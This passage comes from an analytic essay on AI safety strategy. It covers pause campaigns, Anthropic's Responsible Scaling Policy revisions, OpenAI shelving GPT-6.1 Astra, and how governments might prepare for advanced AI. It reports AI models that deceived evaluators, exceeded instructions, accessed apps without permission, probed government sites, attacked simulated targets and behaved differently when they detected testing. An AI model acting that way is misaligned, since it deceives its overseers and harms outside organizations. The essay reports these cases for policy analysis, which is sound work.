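Some critics think a pause would do harm even if campaigners won it. Nora Belrose, another of McLean's respondents, argues that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, that AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended, and that developers would move their work underground or to countries with looser rules. The testing problem is smaller if researchers can keep studying the strongest existing models. Evasion is most serious if only one or two countries pause, which is one reason MIRI wants a worldwide agreement with strong enforcement.

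The two approaches can also help each other. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing advanced AI. MIRI told its supporters that this was an excellent time to ask their representatives to back an international halt. Anthropic's statement may impress politicians more than another warning from MIRI would, because it comes from a company that would have to stop work.

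### Should each organization specialize?

If both approaches might work, the field as a whole can hedge while each organization commits to one. MIRI already assumes something like this in its communications strategy. It chose to be blunt partly because many other groups were building coalitions and making compromises. It left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others because it didn't think it would be good at them.

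Specializing has practical advantages. It is difficult for one organization to have both the trust of the companies it advises and the public reputation for independence it needs to campaign against them. The two kinds of work also take different skills. In 2024, MIRI struggled to find people who wrote very well, argued carefully and shared its view of AI.

Organizations won't necessarily divide the work well if each chooses the approach it thinks is best. Suppose six organizations can each work either inside or outside AI companies. The first to work inside adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, the first to campaign outside adds 2, and each additional organization adds half as much as the previous one that took the same approach. If each asks only which approach is more effective, all six will work inside and add about 5.9 points in total. If each asks what one more organization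 would add, three will choose each approach, and together they will add 8.75.

That calculation assumes that the two groups don't hinder each other. If companies reacted to the campaigns by ignoring their safety advisers, splitting the groups could achieve less than having everyone work on the inside. With these numbers, that would happen if the campaigns undid more than about 54 percent of what the insiders achieved. Hubinger told McLean that the AI company Conjecture was harming the cause by opposing sensible proposals because they didn't go far enough. A campaigner could answer that companies agree to modest proposals only because someone is demanding much more. Neither claim has been tested well enough to estimate the size of these effects.

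Organizations don't need a common strategy to divide the work, but they need to know what the others are doing. MIRI helped by publishing a list of work it wouldn't take on, and in late 2025 it planned to hire someone to keep in touch with allies, including the safety teams at AI companies. But a MIRI employee told donors that the organization wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. That freedom may help MIRI find good ideas, but other groups will find it harder to see which gaps they should fill.

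Donors can do some of the coordinating by funding one group that works with companies and another that campaigns against them, without asking either to soften its message. They should also ask each group what result would make it abandon its strategy. MIRI ended its main research program after about three years, which shows that an organization can commit fully to a strategy and still admit that the strategy has failed.

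AI safety organizations can use different tactics and still depend on the same assumption, such as that advanced AI will arrive soon. Four of McLean's respondents thought that too many people in AI safety adopted the opinions of a few leaders. At the 2026 summit, 73 percent of those surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that AI able to do almost every job would exist by 2035. If such AI doesn't arrive until 2060, campaigners who warned of imminent disaster may lose the public's trust, and advisers who accepted compromises because time was short may regret them. A donor could hedge against that by paying at least one group to plan for a late arrival, even if almost everyone in the field considers it unlikely.

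## AI companies: acting alone or waiting for rivals

Working inside AI companies makes most sense if a careful company can change what its rivals do. Anthropic is the best-documented test of this. Its founders left OpenAI to build a safety-minded competitor, and the company has published its reasoning several times since.

### The bet on taking part

Anthropic's founders took much the same approach as Karnofsky's inside game. They assumed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, so a careful company would have more influence by taking part. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need large models because some dangers appear only in them. It also wanted to avoid speeding up the AI race. It says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and released it only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

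The bet can pay off even if the careful company never leads. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless company is ahead when AI becomes truly dangerous, and 20 percent if a careful one is. A careful newcomer with a 20 percent chance of being ahead lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points. If its rivals also copy enough of its safeguards to cut the risk when they lead from 30 to 27 percent, the total reduction is 4.4 points. But if adding another well-funded competitor makes every company hurry, and this adds 5 points to the risk no matter who leads, the newcomer has raised the overall risk.

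The founders' assumption that others will go ahead anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that joins for this reason gives the others the same reason to continue. Any one company's choice may have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, even though the companies together determine it.

Anthropic hedged its research because it didn't know how hard alignment would be. The 2023 essay described three cases. In the easy one, existing training methods would mostly be enough, and the remaining worries would be problems such as misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was plausible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the hard one, nobody could control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and raise the alarm so that the world could stop. Anthropic planned research to cover all three, and wrote that it should act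 as though the hard case might be true until it had good evidence otherwise.

That hedge covered the company's research better than its business, because in the hard case the company would have to help end the work its investors are paying for. This was easier to promise in 2023 than it is now. *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

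### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which turned the general bet into specific promises. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model was about to reach the next capability level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

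The promise had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

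After that change, the pause was in effect a conditional commitment, but many people read it as unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct that misreading.

Even a conditional promise can change what a company does before anyone invokes the condition. Anthropic's policy required it to build its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger security against theft and filters that block help with biological weapons, before releasing models that might need them. The company counts this pressure on its staff as one of the policy's successes. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has stressed how much effort those protections took, and without a deadline, other teams' priorities might easily have come first.

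### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company commits to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do but does not commit to doing itself. The table summarizes both, using the thresholds as they stood in July.

| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
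|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams can't use the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
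| Sabotage important work from a trusted position, for example by tampering with its successor's training | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test models' alignment | Make a strong case that states, insiders and the AI itself can't cause a catastrophe |

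The two columns nearly match for the first threshold because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ more as AI becomes more capable. For the last threshold, Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee that its models will be safe.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

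Whether the argument is right depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead if it pauses. In the earlier example, the risk was 20 percent with a careful company ahead. Suppose a pause to add safeguards would reduce this to 15 percent if the company kept its lead, but raise it to 30 percent if a careless rival took over. Pausing then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If that chance is 50 percent, pausing raises the risk from 20 to 22.5 percent, and Anthropic's reasoning holds.

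But a pause may also influence others. Williams and Freund point out that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it considered the danger serious, and might have led others to act. If the risk would fall to 5 percent once rivals or governments adopted the same safeguards, then even a company with a 50 percent chance of losing its lead should pause, provided the chance that its pause brings about that response is above about 14 percent. Nobody knows how likely a long pause is to bring about that response, because no leading company has tried one.

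### Thresholds that nobody wants to cross

The second reason for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so its staff had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a model crossed an important threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling that out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for stronger models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

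This supports Anthropic's diagnosis, but it also fits a less flattering explanation, that the company changed a threshold it was about to reach. Both can be true. A company that writes its own thresholds, judges whether it has crossed them and can revise them will find it easiest to revise those that are about to become burdensome.

The new threshold has already proved difficult too. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified this in April and revised it again in July, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly contributed. The second test isn't met if AI is doing much of the research but overall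 progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests it hasn't started. That is reasonable, but AI could be doing most of the research before the second test is met.

Crossing this threshold has less drastic consequences than it used to, so Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed it. The company still has some reason to do so, because its remaining promises to delay work apply only to models above the threshold.

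### Starting low and matching rivals

Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones if its rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund consider this change of baseline one of the important differences between the two policies.

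If AI companies could see what their rivals were doing, the two rules might produce much the same result. Their different defaults matter when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Anthropic can establish 30 percent of the time that its rivals are careful, 30 percent of the time that they are careless, and can't tell the remaining 40 percent of the time. Leaving aside the cases where it has a clear lead, the old rule would keep the strong safeguards 70 percent of the time and the new one only 30 percent. AI companies hide much of their work, so the evidence is probably unclear most of the time.

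Anthropic's current policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards, delaying its own work if necessary. If any competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay its work.

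The second promise is easy to escape because it applies only if every rival is careful. With four rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to be careful, that condition holds only 41 percent of the time, even if Anthropic can observe them perfectly.

None of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic fears this situation, and a pause would have the greatest downsides in it. In its policy, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. It clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom gives rivals little reason to hold back in return, because they can't rely on Anthropic to use it.

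Version 3.0 replaces the pause with transparency. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on others creating similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must both approve. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. By April it had met two, by launching a set of ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were fairly easy, since neither required the security projects to work.

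Four revisions between April and July did not change this structure. One let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report. Without such a demand, an outside review is required only if a model is above the research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Another revision narrowed access inside the company, so that at least 200 employees see the complete report and other staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted one.

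### How far the idea spread

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and they say the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic gained influence by taking part.

It is unclear how much of the change was due to Anthropic. Many companies modeled their frameworks on the RSP, so it fairly clearly influenced what they wrote. But the evaluation group now called METR helped Anthropic develop the idea and was promoting it to others. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, which gave those that hadn't yet done so a reason that didn't depend on Anthropic. Without Anthropic, companies would probably still have published some form of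 safety policy, perhaps a year or two later and with less in it.

The number of frameworks also doesn't show how many of them restrain anyone. A company risks little by publishing a policy, but it could lose customers and its best researchers by pausing. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic's did. If several leading companies have such a clause, they could all loosen their rules after a single careless release.

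Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's RSP may also follow it in dropping their promises to pause, but without adding risk reports or roadmaps. The laws based on these frameworks limit this somewhat, but they mostly require companies to explain what they do. SB 53, for example, was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise.

### Was the retreat justified?

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0. They argue that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Anthropic won't cause the same alarm if it acknowledges a high risk in a report and defends the release. Dropping the promise also gives people who believed it less reason to believe the company's new ones.

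Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else. It could have set a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Anthropic now chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. It replies that there are no established organizations to do broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to hire such reviewers would help create them.

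The critics' strongest objection follows from Anthropic's own argument. If only collective action can make AI safe, a company that gives up acting alone should put much more effort into getting everyone to act. Karnofsky considered sufficient regulation unlikely, but that is a reason to campaign harder for it, unless the campaign is hopeless. Anthropic's record since then is mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for a slowdown, but at least one sympathetic critic found the federal bill the company circulated in the fall too weak.

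Williams and Freund became more positive once they compared the realistic options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used its exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the risk reports, which cover unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. And the company did not weaken any existing protection.

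Their comparison is persuasive about honesty but less so about safety, because it treats the promise as worthless if Anthropic would probably have broken it. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the company would have kept it. In the pause example, with a 10 percent chance of losing the lead, a pause lowers the risk from 20 to 16.5 percent, or by 3.5 percentage points. Even this doubtful promise therefore lowered the expected risk by 0.7 points. Risk reports would have to lower it by at least as much. They may do so, but only if someone, such as a regulator or journalist, acts on the dangers they disclose.

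### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and MIRI's Nate Soares.

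*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes three charges made by CAIS: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about the pause is accurate. The statement's claim that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new policy along with its reasons. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It sought changes that weakened SB 1047, and later endorsed SB 53 when OpenAI and Meta didn't.

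The first charge is an objection to the original bet. Anthropic set out to build the technology it warns about, so the contradiction proves bad faith only to someone who already rejects the idea that powerful AI is coming anyway. But the charge is right that incentives change when a company goes public, because it then has to tell shareholders who bought shares expecting growth, and not just a few sympathetic investors, that it might have to stop.

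Like the coalition that defeated the federal moratorium on state laws, this one was broad because its members had to agree only on what they opposed. Soares wants a worldwide halt. Guillaume Verdon, another signer, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They would give Anthropic opposite instructions, and the statement includes none. The company therefore can't earn a better judgment by doing what the statement asks, and the statement didn't stop the share sale.

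Anthropic had already defended its position on the pause in the policy itself. Its later decision to delay training bears more directly on the charge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that by November 30 the company had delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. The statement may not have influenced this decision, since Amodei had been calling for slower development since September. Still, the company delayed training without a promise that required it to. The weakness of such a voluntary delay is that outsiders have no agreed test for when it should end.

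### The model OpenAI shelved

Another test of whether a company can act alone came in late September 2026, when OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

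Cancelling the model had some drawbacks for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, observes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that investors were showing signs of nervousness about safety problems.

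These costs were probably small for a company of OpenAI's size. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so customers still had a new model to use. It planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, so it kept most of what it had spent on training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up roughly a month or two of sales of a better product. Users who threaten to leave don't always go, and no figures show how many left.

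OpenAI also had selfish reasons to hold back. A business that hires an AI agent doesn't want one that lies to it or uses accounts without permission, and OpenAI was already under pressure over agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. So the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that was dangerous to the world.

There is no clear sign that a rival held back because OpenAI did. Anthropic's delay came two months later, and the company gave its own reasons for it. Better evidence that companies respond to each other comes from before the cancellation. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 12, after Amodei called for slower development, OpenAI's Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, also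 agreed (CNA, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, but it did so hours after disclosing new incidents involving its agents (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Those incidents explain the pause better than Amodei's appeal does.

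A company also gives up much less by stating its agreement than by delaying. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear how far the companies would go. Jackson thinks Google, Meta and Musk's company, which were behind, had huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

The case is evidence against the strongest version of the futility argument, that any company which holds back alone will lose its place. OpenAI held back one model and stayed among the leaders. In the pause example, if a short delay carries only a 5 percent chance of losing the lead, it lowers the risk from 20 to about 16 percent and is clearly worth making. But Anthropic's argument is about a much harder, open-ended pause that lasts until a company has solved a difficult safety problem, and we can't infer the effects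 of that from a gap of a few weeks between releases.

Canceling a release also leaves some of the danger in place. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside organizations during testing, before any customer could use them. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

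Companies could learn more about each other's willingness to hold back if they made promises that were easier to match. A company might promise that if a model fails a named test, it will delay the release by up to 60 days, and by longer if two named rivals promise the same. The shorter delay would be small enough for the company to accept alone. Anthropic's current promises are much vaguer, since they depend on its own judgment of whether competitors can make "strong arguments" for safety. Competition law may be one obstacle to more specific promises, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that the companies can coordinate.

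## Governments: setting rules now or building capacity

Companies can promise to hold back if their rivals do, but only governments can make every company in a country comply. Governments can try to shape advanced AI by writing binding rules now, or hedge by building the ability to write good ones once they know more.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (April 2026), by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest case for preparing first. The essay's argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that AI might, within ten years, change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight. The fourth is that governments need years to build institutions that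 can provide this oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up expertise, information and flexible legal authority. Companies would report sensitive information to the government in confidence and publish the rest, and auditors would later check their work. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would also test models, help companies protect them from theft, and hire many more technical experts.

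Most of this would require little of companies. According to the essay, the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

The argument for waiting relies on examples of rules that quickly became outdated. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the company's earlier experiments, but a fixed cost threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

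Even experts' advice can reverse within a few years. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney recalls that AI safety researchers used to favor including alignment research in models' training data. Many now want to leave it out, because models can learn from it how to evade safeguards. If a law had required the old practice, it might now be making AI more dangerous.

These examples show that early rules can fail, but they don't show how often. In a footnote, Winter and Bullock credit the Montreal Protocol with reversing ozone depletion, so they accept that binding rules sometimes work very well.

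### How much preparation is worth

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth taking, because so much depends on AI going well.

The argument works for the measures they discuss, which are cheap. The US government tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, or $840 million over ten years. If an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, CAISI would pay for itself by lowering the probability of one by about 1 in 12,000.

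But the same calculation doesn't justify a budget a thousand times larger, which would have to lower the probability by 8.4 percentage points. Extra money also stops helping when there is nobody left to hire. Fist and colleagues report that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying AI agreements. Watney, who is building a team to fund this kind of work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects a shortage of people to hold it back more than a lack of money.

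Political capital is even scarcer. A president who uses up his influence in Congress on a larger testing agency may have none left to get a treaty ratified. A measure therefore has to be better than the other things a government could achieve with the same effort, not just better than doing nothing.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

An option is useful only if someone eventually decides whether to use it. Winter and Bullock leave that decision to agencies supervised by elected officials. In a July summary of the argument, Bullock (2026) admitted that people may not agree on when AI has become so advanced that national security requires regulation. One reader replied that this decision is the harder problem.

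Better information may not settle whether to set strict rules now, because officials can value the same losses differently. Suppose the rules would prevent a loss of 50 if AI turns out to be dangerous, but would sacrifice innovation worth 10 whether it does or not. An official who accepts those values would support the rules if the chance of danger is above 20 percent. One who values the lost innovation at 25 would support them only above 50 percent. If the evidence points to 30 percent, the two will disagree about what to do even though they agree on the facts. Watney similarly thinks governments can hedge against disagreements about which future is coming, but have to settle conflicts over values through democratic politics.

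Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which evidence would count. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to write down thresholds for unacceptable risk. If AI crossed one, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety and defense. One of their examples is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. In December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. If that threshold had been in force, officials would at least have had the specific question of whether AI had crossed it to debate.

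The US government hasn't settled who would make the decision either. A bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary. The president, meanwhile, has put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new group on AI (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, an emergency could begin with a dispute over who was in charge.

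### How the option can lapse

Waiting is valuable only if the government can still act once it learns whether the danger is real. With the figures above and a 30 percent chance of danger, strict rules now prevent an average loss of 15 and cost 10, for a net gain of 5. If the government waits and is certain to be able to act in time, it bears the cost of the rules only if they are needed, so its average gain is 12. If it might be too late, the average gain is 12 multiplied by the chance of acting in time, so waiting is better only if that chance is above about 42 percent.

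Suppose that chance is 20 percent for an unprepared government and 80 percent for a prepared one. Waiting gains 2.4 for the unprepared government and 9.6 for the prepared one, so the first should regulate now and the second should wait. Radical optionality therefore justifies delaying rules only if the government actually prepares. A legislature that cites the essay to reject strict rules, and then doesn't fund the testing agency, has chosen the worst of these options.

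The United States may have little chance of acting in time. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Watney wrote in July 2026 that researchers at AI companies saw a realistic chance of runaway self-improvement beginning within 12 to 24 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, most of the Act would take effect in July 2028, at the end of the researchers' 24 months. The essay's fourth assumption, that governments need years to build capacity, is therefore a problem for its own strategy if AI advances quickly.

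Governments can also lose the option through theft or a bad law. Winter and Bullock point out that if a foreign government steals a model, the United States can no longer decide how people use it. Hashim argues that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in the fall could have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

Congress could avoid the delay by passing a conditional rule now. The law would impose few duties until a stated event occurred, such as a model failing a particular test, and the rest would then apply without another vote. Winter and Bullock include such if-then rules among their suggestions. These rules would work only if the trigger were specific enough that companies and officials couldn't spend months disputing it.

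### Powers that officials could abuse

Critics worry that governments given new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but reply that their measures mostly let governments gather information, a power that is harder to abuse than the power to close a company, and that legislators should supervise the agencies involved. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

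They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. As an example of the danger, they cite a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic. In their view, the government appeared to be abusing wartime and security powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

This omission makes the option safer but also weaker. A government that followed their list would have reports, testers and whistleblowers, so it would probably hear about a dangerous model. But it might then have to ask Congress for the power to stop the model, which could take a year. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose a compromise in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The government could halt a model only if it posed a "serious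 and immediate danger," and companies would have a right to due process.

Agencies can also lose the expertise that makes them useful. A reader of Bullock's summary pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, so the president can now fire its members at will. Expert staff may not stay at an agency that changes direction with each president. For this reason, Watney wants support from both parties, so that a new administration revises the institutions it inherits instead of dismantling them.

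### The case for binding rules now

Supporters of immediate rules point to past failures. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI to social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law that applies to all of them, because the most careless company is unlikely to accept monitors voluntarily.

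That is a strong argument against relying on voluntary reporting, but Winter and Bullock also want mandatory reports and, eventually, mandatory audits. The disagreement is over whether the government should also be able to refuse a release or set safety standards that a company has to meet.

Whether such rules would work depends on capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that one proposed framework's requirement to assess models before release has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Otherwise, officials will have to approve models they haven't properly examined or hold up safe ones. The institute also notes that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

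A rule can also help build capacity. If the law requires an agency to assess every leading model, the agency has a much better case for money and staff, and its testers get regular practice. Congress could still give it the duty without the budget, so supporters of early rules have to fight for the agency's funding too. It would also be reasonable to delay a licensing requirement until the agency has hired enough people to enforce it.

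### Testing the low-regret lists

Several groups have tried to identify policies that governments won't regret. Fist and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published their list in August 2026. They aren't sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations with low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its dangers never arrive. Watney says there is "essentially no downside" to a well-funded CAISI.

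The table shows how three of their recommendations would fare in three futures. In the last column, the United States and China have tried and failed to reach an agreement on AI.

| Measure | Slow progress | Fast progress | Failed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund CAISI with at least $84 million a year | Useful, since today's models already pose cybersecurity risks | Very useful if the staff are in place early enough | Useful for enforcing domestic rules |
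| Spend $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens | Useful against natural outbreaks | Useful, but attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do | As useful as before |
| Build prototypes that verify how AI chips are being used | Of limited use | Very useful if they are ready and both governments want a deal | Of some use to national regulators |

The early-warning system comes closest to a no-regret move. It would use genetic sequencing to look for unfamiliar pathogens in samples from travelers, hospitals and wastewater. Researchers still dispute how much AI helps novices make biological weapons, and Fist and colleagues report that in mid-2025 the measured effect wasn't significant. The system would be worth building even if AI never helped anyone make such a weapon, because natural pandemics will continue.

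Funding CAISI is nearly as good a bet, but a weak agency that companies could influence might approve dangerous models and give the public false confidence.

Verification, as before, is a good option but not a no-regret move. Fist and colleagues propose a group of companies, donors and government agencies that would set up test equipment and pay for competitions. In the most ambitious competition, teams would agree on limits for their own small computing clusters and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for catching others. A suitable cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. That is cheap if the work leads to a treaty, but if AI progresses slowly, few governments will want the results.

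### The American lead as a contested target

Seven of the 23 recommendations would extend the American lead over China. They include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and faster construction of power plants and data centers. Fist and colleagues think such steps together could lengthen the lead from about eight months to more than two years. That would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

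The case for these measures assumes that a longer American lead is good, which is one of the main points in dispute. Someone who wants an early agreement with China may worry that tighter controls would make China less willing to negotiate, or persuade its leaders that the United States intends to win the race. Someone who wants a worldwide halt would regret the new data centers. Fist and colleagues reply that a lead gives the United States leverage. They may be right, but a policy isn't low-regret if it helps in one plausible future and does serious harm in another.

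A failed agreement doesn't settle the question either, because a larger lead would then protect the United States from Chinese systems but might also have contributed to the failure. Fist and colleagues themselves call even a two-year lead fragile, because someone could steal the leading model.

Better protection against such theft is the least contested of the seven, since it denies China nothing it is entitled to. RAND has written security guidelines for data centers that would have to withstand the most capable attackers. It estimates that a small secure facility would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million.

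### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has also tested how officials might react to an AI emergency. Its 2025 paper *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players took the roles of senior US national security officials. In the scenario, cyberattacks had killed Americans, and nobody knew whether a foreign government, some other group or an AI system acting on its own was responsible.

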